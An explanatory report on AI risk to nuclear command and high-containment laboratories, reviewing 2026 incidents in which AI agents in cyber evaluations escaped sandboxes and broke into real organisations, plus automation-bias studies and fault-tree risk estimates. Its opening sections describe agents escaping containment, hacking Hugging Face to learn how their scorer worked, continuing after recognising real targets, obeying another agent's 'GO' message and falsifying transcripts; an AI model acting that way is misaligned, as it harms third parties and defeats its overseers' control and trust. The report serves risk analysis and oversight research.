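The largest of the 2026 incidents began with an OpenAI test of how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, virtual computers meant to keep them off the internet and, in this test, apart from one another. The agents got out through a shared service, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

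METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff members of the AI evaluation non-profit and a researcher from Redwood Research, reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They also gained administrator-level access to part of the company's infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report.

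Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Some were impossible, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many already had the answer but wrongly expected the scorer to reject it because of how they had obtained it.

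Some agents refused to join in, writing in their reasoning that the attack was unethical. Others noted that the attack was outside their task but continued anyway. One stopped because the target was a real company, then resumed when another agent posted "GO" on the message board, as if the message gave it permission.

OpenAI missed several chances to stop the agents. One of its teams saw forbidden internet access in late May. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. OpenAI took the compromised service offline on 5 July and resumed testing two days later. It did not detect the later activity until 19 July, after the attack on Hugging Face had ended.

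The test ran without the safeguards on OpenAI's public products. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could make such behaviour more than 100 times less likely. It also says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. Both claims come from the company responsible, and METR did not check OpenAI's report. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI tools to read the agents' records, though they describe these tools as often unreliable.

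The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left the connection open. In the most serious incident, a model reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic had managed to contact two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

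Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' aims, because the models mostly treated the real systems as part of the exercise. That explanation fits less well for Claude Opus 4.7, which recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real but continued each time. A newer research model stopped once it recognised that its target was real. Anthropic cautions that three incidents are too few to show that newer models behave better.

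The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar problem the same month. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a test in which AISI had deliberately given them internet access. The news site Cyber Daily reports 19 such actions across 10 of the 122 runs. OpenAI says one of its models was involved in two of the actions and another company's models in the rest.

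AISI found unsanctioned actions of any kind in about 8% of runs of a single test with open internet access. Anthropic counted only break-ins and found them in about one in 23,500 runs, across a very large and varied set. Neither figure is a general rate of misbehaviour.

### Tests on simulated networks

AISI also runs planned attacks on simulated networks, including one with industrial control equipment. That simulation, called Cooling Tower, is the closest available test to an attack on a laboratory's ventilation controls. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack. Another simulation, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours.

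In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the corporate attack in 3 of 10 attempts but never completed the industrial one, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It got stuck on the ordinary computer systems in the industrial simulation, so the failure revealed little about its ability to attack control equipment. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model was the first to complete both attacks, succeeding in 6 of 10 attempts at the corporate attack and 3 of 10 at the industrial one.

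The model succeeded in three of ten attempts, which is statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The conditions also favoured the attacker, because AISI gave the model access to the network at the start, nobody defended the network, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI therefore could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

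Later models may be more capable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. This is the developer's own assessment of general hacking ability, so it is weaker evidence about industrial controls than a test on them would be.

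### Whether the cases carry over

None of these accounts describes an agent reaching a high-containment laboratory or a nuclear command network, although some of the affected organisations remain unnamed. The known targets were mainly online services and company databases, where an intruder can do serious damage just by copying or changing data. An intruder in a laboratory or a missile force would also have to get past barriers that do not depend entirely on software.

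| Barrier | How it helps | Where it may fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | An agent on the internet has no direct route in | People still bring in updates, spare parts and portable drives |
| Hardwired interlocks | They respond to a physical condition, so an intruder cannot switch them off by changing software | Some laboratory interlocks work through the control system itself |
| Physical keys | Software cannot turn a key | Electronic door locks may be on the network |
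| Human crews | People can check other evidence or refuse to act | They may see only what the network shows them |

These barriers make a launch by a stray agent very unlikely. Another agent acted on a "GO" message, but a missile crew would need an order with valid codes. False or missing information is a more plausible danger in nuclear command. In a laboratory, the more plausible outcome is a loss of airflow or a disabled alarm. The harm would depend on whether anyone was handling a pathogen and whether the other barriers held.

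Other weaknesses in the 2026 incidents are common to almost any large organisation. Anthropic's incidents involved a contractor, and each side had misunderstood how the other had set up the test. Laboratories and armed forces also use contractors. OpenAI's agents escaped through a service meant for installing approved software. A maintenance link into a building's controls is similar, because it also has to cross the security boundary to be useful.

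Misconfiguration is also hard to rule out, even for specialists. When AISI let several models examine its live systems, the models found and exploited critical flaws unknown to its staff, including misconfigured access controls. A laboratory could likewise be wrong to believe that its ventilation network is isolated, and might not discover the mistake until someone tests the network.

An AI agent could enter a laboratory's network even if its task has nothing to do with the laboratory. Anthropic's models reached some of their victims largely by chance. One company had the same name as the fictional target in the test, and another automatically installed the malicious software to scan it. In the third incident, the model scanned about 9,000 targets before finding one it could break into, and an exposed building controller could have been among them.

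The case that an AI agent could gain unauthorised access is stronger for laboratories than for nuclear command. Some laboratories have networked controls and share a network with a larger institution, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed an attack on simulated industrial equipment in AISI's tests. For nuclear command, the incidents mainly show that a developer can be wrong about whether its agents are contained. They provide little evidence about whether an agent could get into a closed military network.

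### Telling an accident from an order

An intrusion into a nuclear network could be dangerous even if it changed nothing, because the victim would have to guess its purpose. *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, a September 2026 Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes proposals by Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University. Sisson points out that an autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or come under someone else's control. The country under attack might have only minutes to decide whether the other government had ordered the attack.

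Evidence from the network may not show whether an intrusion came from a stray agent or a deliberate attack. If both would leave the same traces, then by Bayes' rule, finding those traces does not change the odds between them. The victim would have to rely on what it already believed about its rival, and in a crisis it would probably believe the worst.

Sisson argues that only humans should have the authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command system or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang proposes explicitly banning AI from deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and adding protections for energy, finance and healthcare. He also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries cannot use the same words for different degrees of autonomy.

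Such rules would restrain a government tempted to delegate these attacks to a machine. They would do less to prevent an incident like the one at Hugging Face, where nobody had delegated the attack. They could even make a stray agent look more suspicious. If both countries had promised that only people would start such attacks, the victim might conclude that a person had started the agent's attack.

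Jiang's proposal for a military hotline for AI incidents addresses this problem more directly. One government could use it to tell the other that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. Jiang is also concerned that one country's automated defences might respond to suspicious activity, and that the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before anyone understood what had happened.

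A hotline does not help if one side refuses to answer, as Chinese officials did when the United States called about the suspected spy balloon in February 2023. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted in The Straits Times, says nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the United States until the top leadership has agreed on a response, which may take days.

The caller may not know the truth in time either. OpenAI connected the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents nine days after the break-in began, and Anthropic took about three months to discover its earliest incidents. A government that had ordered an attack would also have reason to call and claim it was an accident, so a truthful caller would need evidence to be believed. The agent's records might not be reliable evidence. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined.

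An early call could be useful even if the caller said only that the matter was under investigation, because it would give the other side a reason to wait. Neither government had publicly endorsed the proposals when Reuters reported on them.

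## Whether a human check catches machine errors

Most safeguards on automated systems depend at some point on a person noticing that a machine is wrong and stopping it. For example, officers compare missile warnings with raw sensor data, operators approve targets, and engineers respond to pressure alarms. Experiments suggest that the number of errors people catch varies a great deal with the conditions.

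### Trusting a machine too much or too little

Automation bias leads people to follow a machine's wrong advice, as a Patriot crew did in 2003 (an error of commission), or to fail to act because the machine raised no alarm (an error of omission). In *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, Stein (2026) warns that reviewers treat the lack of an alert as evidence that nothing is wrong, even if the system could not have detected the problem.

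The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's correct output in favour of one's own judgement. False alarms often cause people to stop using automation, according to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). Making staff more suspicious of a machine could reduce automation bias but increase algorithm aversion, so a test of a human check needs to measure both.

### Experiments with aircraft, mammograms and chatbots

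Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested roughly 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. They practised five times with feedback, then did ten rounds in which they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described this source as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

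People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with a recommendation. After AI advice, the estimated chance of a change was 19% for the people least familiar with AI, peaked at 29% for those with moderate familiarity, and fell to 22% for the most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn compare this peak to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their knowledge. Participants who got every practice round wrong changed their answers more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for those who got every round right.

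These figures measure reliance on advice rather than error, because changing an answer is sensible when the advice is right. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) separates the two. It reports a 2025 repeat of the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compares them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier study. The comparison uses the easier rounds, in which a careful person could verify the answer. When the AI was wrong, the cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the comparison group about 18%, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and views of AI.

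The cadets also paid more attention than the public to how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when it was described as extensively tested and 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. The description made almost no difference to how often the public changed theirs.

Military training may not explain the gap. The cadets volunteered for the survey, and they got 77% correct in practice, compared with 52% for the public. With two possible answers, the public did little better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. Adjusting for practice scores may not fully remove this difference.

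Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, which would make algorithm aversion far more common than automation bias. That figure is probably too high, because the researchers appear to have included rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. The 702 members of the public did 3,510 easier rounds, and about 45% of all rounds included AI advice, which gives about 1,580 easier rounds with advice. The researchers counted 1,592. If so, someone who kept a correct answer after the AI confirmed it would count as having rejected correct advice. The same problem would make automation bias look too rare, because wrong advice cannot mislead someone whose first answer was already wrong.

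The aircraft experiments may also understate automation bias because participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, which is known to reduce over-reliance. Many real systems show the machine's answer first. The experiments also could not measure errors of omission.

Radiologists often failed to catch wrong AI suggestions in a study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

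Language models can also argue for their advice. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed science and logic questions with a model that argued for a set answer. Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation went on to follow the model 67% of the time if it had always been right and 21% of the time if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so people had not learned to tell the two apart. Reliance started high and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion.

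Doctors trained to use AI can also be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* compared doctors who saw wrong recommendations from a language model with doctors who saw only correct ones. Those who saw errors scored about 14 percentage points below the other group's 84.9%, according to a healthcare newsletter by Patel.

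Some evidence from real clinics is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, found no detectable sign that doctors had copied the chatbot's assessments into their notes. But the trial examined changes in the notes, not whether doctors would catch a wrong assessment.

### How the catch rate changes the risk

The catch rate is the share of a machine's errors that the reviewer stops. The share of all cases in which an error gets through is:

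Errors that pass = machine's error rate × (1 − catch rate)

As a hypothetical example, suppose a machine is wrong once in 100 cases and a human reviewer catches 90% of its errors. In 1,000 cases, the machine makes ten errors, the reviewer catches nine, and one passes. If haste cuts the catch rate to 30%, seven pass, even though the machine is as accurate as before.

| Machine's error rate | Catch rate | Errors that pass in 1,000 cases |
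|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 1 |
| 1 in 100 | 30% | 7 |
| 1 in 500 | 30% | 1.4 |

In the last row, the machine makes a fifth as many errors, but more errors get through than before if its reliability leads the reviewer to stop looking carefully. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, provides some evidence for this effect. It found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

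Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, propose a similar calculation for nuclear command. In their example, an AI system invents data about a threat, and the risk depends on the chance that backup systems fail to correct the data and that operators fail to check it against the original source. They suggest that states could agree to keep the risk of accidental launch below a limit, such as one in 10 million a year. However, it is hard to estimate how often operators would catch the error, and Saltini and Pan accept that such methods measure human and organisational failures poorly.

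### What sets the catch rate

More time helps, but only if the reviewer has something to check. In Horowitz and Kahn's harder rounds, which gave people less time or hid more of the aircraft, participants changed their answers about 3 percentage points more often. The effect was small, but even the easier rounds were very short. When a distinguishing feature was completely hidden, extra time would not have revealed it.

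Giving reviewers independent information is therefore at least as important. Automation bias increases as an output gets harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. A reviewer who sees only the machine's conclusion can't detect a plausible mistake, because they can only judge whether the conclusion is plausible.

Training seems to help most when it makes people better at the task itself. The experienced radiologists caught more errors than the inexperienced ones, while Horowitz and Kahn's results suggest that a little general knowledge of AI can make people rely on it more.

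Reviewers also need the authority to refuse, and the organisation has to listen to them. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes how faulty accounting software at the British Post Office led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local branches. Despite substantial evidence that the software was wrong, those who relied on it preferred the unlikely explanation that hundreds of branch managers were thieves. Better evidence would have helped little while nobody with power was willing to act on it.

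The machine's past performance matters too, but people can learn from it only if they find out when the machine was wrong. Otherwise, a machine that often makes mistakes can appear to have a perfect record.

### A leader, a targeting operator and a laboratory engineer

A leader with minutes to respond to a missile warning is badly placed to check it. The leader mostly sees information that officers and software have already processed, and has no experience of real attacks to compare it with. Shanahan warns that in a real crisis there may be no time to ask how AI shaped the intelligence behind a recommendation. AI advice may also discourage a leader from admitting uncertainty and waiting, which could be the most useful response. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people given AI advice were less willing to admit uncertainty, even when the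 advice was wrong and they had an incentive to be accurate.

Leaders may also trust a system too little. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) cites the Chinese scholar Lu Chuanying, who expects opaque AI to make people doubt its output in an emergency. Both problems suggest that the most effective check comes earlier, from officers who can see data from separate sensors. Even they may become less careful as the system improves. Petrov distrusted a new system in 1983, but he might have believed it after ten years without a false alarm.

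An operator who approves one target a minute would approve 1,000 in about 17 hours. With the invented rates above, a hurried check would let seven wrong targets through. The operator may never learn which ones they were, and so have no feedback to correct misplaced trust. Software also lets far fewer people do the work. Kahn and colleagues report that an American corps using the Maven system needed only 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 in the Iraq war.

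The rules commanders set can matter more than how carefully an operator checks each target. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that Israeli officers had only seconds to check Lavender's targets were probably wrong, and that the way the system was used reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. If so, giving officers more time would not have prevented errors that the rules allowed.

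A laboratory engineer usually has more time and can look at a separate pressure gauge or inspect the fan. Repeated false alarms are the main threat to this check. If only one alarm in 50 signals a real fault (another invented number), an engineer who resets every alarm without looking will be right 98% of the time, and that record will make the habit seem reasonable. A sensitive alarm may do little harm each time it goes off for no reason, but over many months it can lead staff to ignore a real one. Fixing the cause of the false alarms is better than telling the engineer to be more vigilant.

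### When the human check makes things worse

People also make mistakes under stress, so removing automation can increase the risk. The crew of the Vincennes misread correct data from its combat system, and most members of the public in the aircraft experiment could barely do the task unaided. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI support made an accurate decision about ten times as likely.

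A human check can even produce more errors than it removes, because the reviewer may overrule the machine when it is right. Let *e* be the machine's error rate, *c* the catch rate and *r* the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly rejects. The total error rate is:

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*r*

With the original invented numbers, the machine alone makes ten errors in 1,000 cases. A reviewer who catches 90% of them but also rejects 2% of the correct outputs misses one error and adds about 20, for a total of about 21. The check reduces the total only if the reviewer wrongly rejects fewer than about 0.9% of correct outputs.

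This is a serious objection to adding a human check everywhere, but it treats all errors as equally bad. Wrongly launching a nuclear weapon is far worse than wrongly waiting, at least for a country whose submarines could still retaliate. It would be reasonable to accept twenty unnecessary delays to prevent nine mistaken launches. The choice is harder for a ship's crew defending against missiles, since wrongly holding fire could kill them. The argument for a human check is therefore strongest where the machine's action is irreversible and refusing it would do little harm.

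Accepting the objection also doesn't require removing the person, because a machine could check human decisions, for example by warning a crew that the aircraft they think is descending is actually climbing.

### Comparing the remedies

Showing how uncertain the machine is costs little and takes almost no extra time. The cadets' results suggest that people who understand the task can use this information, but the public largely ignored it. It helps only if it is accurate. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations of the machine's output can increase over-reliance, though they reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. A targeting operator would probably benefit more from a recent image of the building than from a paragraph explaining why the software classified it as a military site.

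Designers can also hide the machine's answer until the reviewer has given their own. This keeps the reviewer's judgement independent, but it takes longer and is practical only if the reviewer can do the task unaided.

Adding more warnings is a weaker remedy. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita describe the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in which the driver was watching a film and had ignored several alerts. Tesla recalled two million cars in 2023 and added more prominent alerts through a software update. Four months later, American regulators opened an investigation that covered the update.

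A second team can help much more if it has separate data. Suppose seven errors in 1,000 get past a hurried reviewer. If a second team independently catches 90% of those, only 0.7 in 1,000 would remain. If the second team looks at the same screen and makes the same mistakes, all seven still pass, and each team may be less careful because it expects the other to find problems. Adding a team with separate data suits missile warning, where separate sensors already exist and the cost of more staff is small compared with the possible harm. Checking every target in a large air campaign this way would be much more expensive.

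Drills with planted errors give staff the kind of feedback that made people more discerning in experiments by Jones and colleagues. They also let an organisation measure how often staff catch errors, though a precise estimate requires many trials. If staff catch 27 of 30 planted errors, the measured rate is 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 73% to 98%. The measured rate may also be too high, because staff who know they are in a drill may be unusually alert. NORAD's false alarm of 1979 began when test data entered a live warning system, so drills must stay separate from such systems.

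Slowing decisions gives people time to use the other information they have. A laboratory can usually stop work while an engineer checks an alarm. Commanders could limit how many targets each operator approves in an hour, but they would miss some that move. A government can do little to slow its response to a missile warning unless it gives up the option to launch under attack.

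## How likely these failures are and how much harm they could do

No nuclear war has started by mistake, and no investigator has traced an epidemic to a laboratory's control software, so nobody can estimate the chance of either by counting past cases. Analysts instead split the accident into smaller failures, estimate how likely each one is and combine the estimates.

### A fault tree for mistaken nuclear war

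A fault tree shows the accident at the top and the events that could cause it underneath. Analysts multiply the probabilities of events that must all happen, and add the rates of causes that would each be enough alone.

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, built a tree for the United States and Russia. Its top event is a launch by leaders who mistake a false alarm for an attack. The main path follows the American warning conferences. A false alarm leads to a threat assessment conference, officers promote it to a missile attack conference, and leaders decide to launch. The rate along this path is:

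Mistaken launches per year = serious false alarms per year × chance of promotion × chance of launch

In an invented example with two serious alarms a year, a 1% chance that each is promoted and a one-in-three chance that a promoted alarm leads to a launch, the launch rate is about 0.0067 a year, or one launch every 150 years on average. The model assumes that alarms arrive at random at a steady rate. At a launch rate of *x* a year, the chance of at least one launch in *t* years is 1 − e^(−*xt*), which in this example is about 18% over 30 years.

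A second path applies only in a crisis, when an alarm from a single type of sensor may be enough if officers cannot explain it in time. If leaders have *w* minutes to decide and officers take *y* minutes on average to explain an alarm, the chance that it is still unexplained at the deadline is:

e^(−*w*/*y*)

The model's most likely value for *y* is 3.5 minutes. If an apparent attack came from land-based missiles, American leaders would have about 20 minutes to decide, and 0.3% of alarms would still be unexplained by then. If it came from submarines near the coast, they would have about three minutes, and about 40% of alarms would still be unexplained. Barrett and colleagues put the most likely decision time for Russian leaders facing an apparent submarine attack at practically zero.

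The tree also includes a terrorist nuclear explosion that resembles an attack by the other country, but this adds far fewer serious alarms than ordinary faults do.

| Input | Value in the model | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms reaching a threat assessment conference | None or two a year | American figures for 1977–1983 |
| Lesser alarms that officers had to evaluate | 43 to 255 a year | The same seven years |
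| Chance of a US–Russian crisis | 0% to 6% a year, most likely 2% | The Cuban Missile Crisis and a few lesser alerts |
| Chance that leaders launch on a serious false alarm in calm times | One in three on average | One case, the Norwegian rocket of 1995 |
| The same chance in a crisis | Anything from 0% to 100% | No cases |

The paper's preprint gives an average risk of 2% a year and a median of 0.9%, with a 90% range of 0.02% to 7%.

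When Barrett and colleagues assumed instead that leaders would believe an alarm only in a crisis, the average fell to 1%, the median to 0.3% and the bottom of the range to one in 100,000. No single uncertain input dominated the results. The most influential were the time to decide, the number of serious alarms, whether the attack seemed to come from submarines and the chance that leaders would launch.

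The launch probability is the weakest of these. Leaders considered a launch once, in 1995, and decided against it. With no prior knowledge assumed, the statistical method gives an average chance of one in three based on that one refusal. This figure reflects how little anyone knows and is not evidence that a president would launch a third of the time. If the true chance in calm times were one in 30, that part of the risk would be ten times smaller.

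The absence of a mistaken war so far does little to narrow the range. At a risk of 2% a year, the chance of no such war in the model's 37 years, from 1975 to 2012, would still have been about 47%. Barrett and colleagues calculated that this history could rule out only an average risk above about 8% a year. Extending their calculation to 2026 lowers that limit to about 6%.

The alarm figures are more than 40 years old, because NORAD stopped publishing them in the mid-1980s. Barrett and colleagues think their crisis estimate is probably too high, since it is based mostly on the Cold War, but they also left out many ways the system could fail. They advise readers to trust the ranges and trends more than any particular value.

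The comparisons between policies are probably more reliable, because an error in a shared input affects both sides. The median risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.3% if both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, and to 0.5% if both secretly took their forces off alert half the time. Each measure has a drawback that the model leaves out. For example, a country that expected submarines to stay far away would be more exposed to a surprise attack from close by.

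### Where AI would enter the tree

AI could change almost every term, and often in either direction.

| Term | How AI could lower the risk | How AI could raise it |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms per year | Recognise faults and harmless launches | Invent a threat, or pass on data that an intruder has altered |
| Time to explain an alarm | Compare sensor data faster | Give an answer that officers cannot quickly check |
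| Chance of promotion | Show that sensors disagree | Introduce the same error into data from both sensors |
| Chance of launch | Give leaders a clearer picture and more time | Lead them to trust a wrong assessment |
| Chance of a crisis | Help to verify arms control agreements | Find hidden missiles, giving their owner a reason to fire first |

Several of the harmful effects match the problems listed in the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*: false output, over-reliance by people, and tampering with data or code. It recommends testing the AI together with its operators when they are tired, distracted or under pressure. Such a test would help estimate the chances of promotion and launch in the tree, which tests of the software alone cannot do.

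*Out of the Loop Again* (2025) cites research suggesting that AI could reduce both false alarms and missed attacks. But fewer false alarms would not necessarily reduce the risk of war in proportion. In the 2013 model, fewer alarms mean fewer past rejections by officers, so the model assigns each new alarm a higher chance of promotion. This is mainly a statistical effect, though officers may also question alarms less as they become rarer. If alarms halved and each became twice as likely to reach the president, the risk would not change.

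AI could also affect the tree without changing any sensor. Barrett and colleagues quote Blair's account that during the Cold War, NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence about the other side's intentions. Positive signs from any two were enough for high confidence. Under such a rule, an AI forecast that an attack was likely could count as one sign, and a single false alarm from a sensor could count as the other.

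Blair also reported that in a nuclear crisis NORAD would have treated the unexplained loss of a sensor as a sign of attack, because saboteurs might have caused it. The current rules are secret, but if a similar one applies today, an AI component could add to the apparent evidence of an attack just by crashing during a crisis.

Speed is another mixed benefit. In the model, explaining an alarm faster lowers the risk, but deciding faster does not. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists' summary of a meeting of more than 60 specialists, one panellist argued that slow human channels can calm a crisis. AI would therefore help most if leaders used the minutes it saved to check the warning.

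Saltini and Pan suggest limiting the risk of an accidental launch to one in 10 million a year, far below these figures. The average in the 2013 model is 200,000 times higher, and the bottom of its range is 2,000 times higher. A country could not prove compliance from experience, since that would take about 30 million years without an accident, so it would have to rely on a model with many of the same gaps. Saltini and Pan think even a failed attempt to quantify the risk would be worthwhile, because it would show that a promise of human control is not enough.

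### Escapes per laboratory-year

The equivalent calculation for laboratories has two main terms:

Epidemics per laboratory-year = infections per laboratory-year × chance that an infection starts an epidemic

The best-known estimate comes from the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby, who in 2014 called for a halt to experiments that make influenza more transmissible. They used American records showing four infections in about 2,000 laboratory-years at BSL-3, or 0.2% per laboratory-year. Based on simulations and simpler models, they put the chance that one infection with such a virus would spread widely at 5% to 60%. Multiplying the two gives a pandemic risk of roughly 0.01% to 0.1% for each year that one laboratory does this work.

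Ron Fouchier, a Dutch virologist who ran some of these experiments, replied that the risk was negligible. The American infections involved other pathogens in ordinary BSL-3 laboratories. His staff worked in a more secure facility, with vaccination, better protective equipment, and plans to treat and isolate anyone exposed. These are good reasons to expect a lower infection rate, but it is unclear how much lower, because his estimate depends on how much protection each precaution adds and whether the precautions fail independently. If a worker does not notice an exposure, for example, treatment and isolation both fail.

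Both terms are estimated from very few cases. Four infections in 2,000 laboratory-years are statistically compatible with a true rate of about 0.05% to 0.5%, without allowing for unreported infections. For the second term, the six SARS escapes of 2003 and 2004 are among the few examples. One spread to other people and none caused a large epidemic, but six cases are too few to rule out a chance of a large epidemic as high as 39% per escape. SARS also spreads differently from influenza, and health workers were already looking for it.

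The influenza estimate does not apply to every high-containment laboratory. Most do not work with a virus that is both new to people and easily spread, and many pathogens dangerous to staff rarely spread between people.

It is also of little use for assessing automated controls, because it starts with infected workers rather than failures of equipment such as fans. In the American data that Lv and colleagues cite, mechanical failures and failures of protection accounted for 5.82% of incident causes. If each incident were equally likely to infect someone, doubling such failures would raise the infection rate by about 6%, and eliminating them would lower it by the same amount. Too few releases have exposed many people at once to estimate a separate rate for them.

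### How many people could die

A nuclear war could kill people through blast, heat and radiation. It could then kill more through hunger, the most disputed of these effects, if smoke from burning cities blocked enough sunlight to ruin harvests.

Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues published the most widely cited recent estimates in the journal *Nature Food* in 2022:

| War | Warheads used | Direct deaths | Deaths from hunger by the end of the second year |
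|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, smallest case | 100 | 27 million | About 255 million |
| United States and Russia | 4,400 | 360 million | More than 5 billion |

The hunger figures depend on the assumption that international food trade stops, and on how much soot rises into the stratosphere, the layer above most weather, where it can stay for years. Rain soon washes out soot lower down.

In 2018, a team at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated a similar 100-warhead war and found that too little soot would rise high enough to cause a nuclear winter. Robock and others objected that the simulated target, based on a suburb of Atlanta, contained much less fuel than a dense South Asian city.

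*Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (National Academies, 2025), a review ordered by Congress, did not settle the argument over how nuclear war would affect the climate. Its committee set out four scenarios for future modelling, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads, but did no modelling of its own. It found that researchers know little about how much fuel modern cities contain, how rubble burns, how high the smoke would rise and how quickly rain would remove it. It also found that uncertainty is greatest about the fires and about how people and economies would respond, and that uncertainty builds up at each step from explosion to famine. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) describes scientists as still divided.

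The committee also said that combatants would more plausibly use about half their weapons than all of them, which is what some earlier studies assumed. This is a reason to treat the highest estimates with caution, but it is less reassuring about direct deaths, which do not depend on a nuclear winter. Even the smallest war in the table would kill 27 million people before any effect on harvests.

The range of possible harm is even wider for pathogens. Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated that an escaped pandemic influenza strain could kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people, depending mainly on how many people it infected and how deadly it was. Most releases would kill far fewer people. The release at Sverdlovsk, for example, caused 66 recorded deaths.

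### Whether AI could cause extinction

A 2025 RAND study examined the narrower question of whether AI could kill every human if it tried. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team concluded that nuclear weapons would probably not be enough, even if an AI system launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads. People are too numerous and too widely scattered, and the weapons could not contaminate all usable farmland.

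The team considered extinction by pandemic plausible but very difficult to bring about. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. An AI system would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. More generally, it would need to aim at extinction, control the physical systems involved, persuade people to help, hide its actions, and keep operating after society collapsed.

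Vermeer says none of these scenarios could happen by accident. This is reassuring about extinction, but the study has little bearing on most failures in laboratories and command systems, which can happen without hostile intent. A false alarm that led to a nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people and still fall far short of the study's threshold.

### What forecasters expect

In a 2024 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median nuclear expert gave a 5% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The median for superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, was 1%. Spread evenly over the period, these estimates equal annual risks of about one in 400 and one in 2,000.

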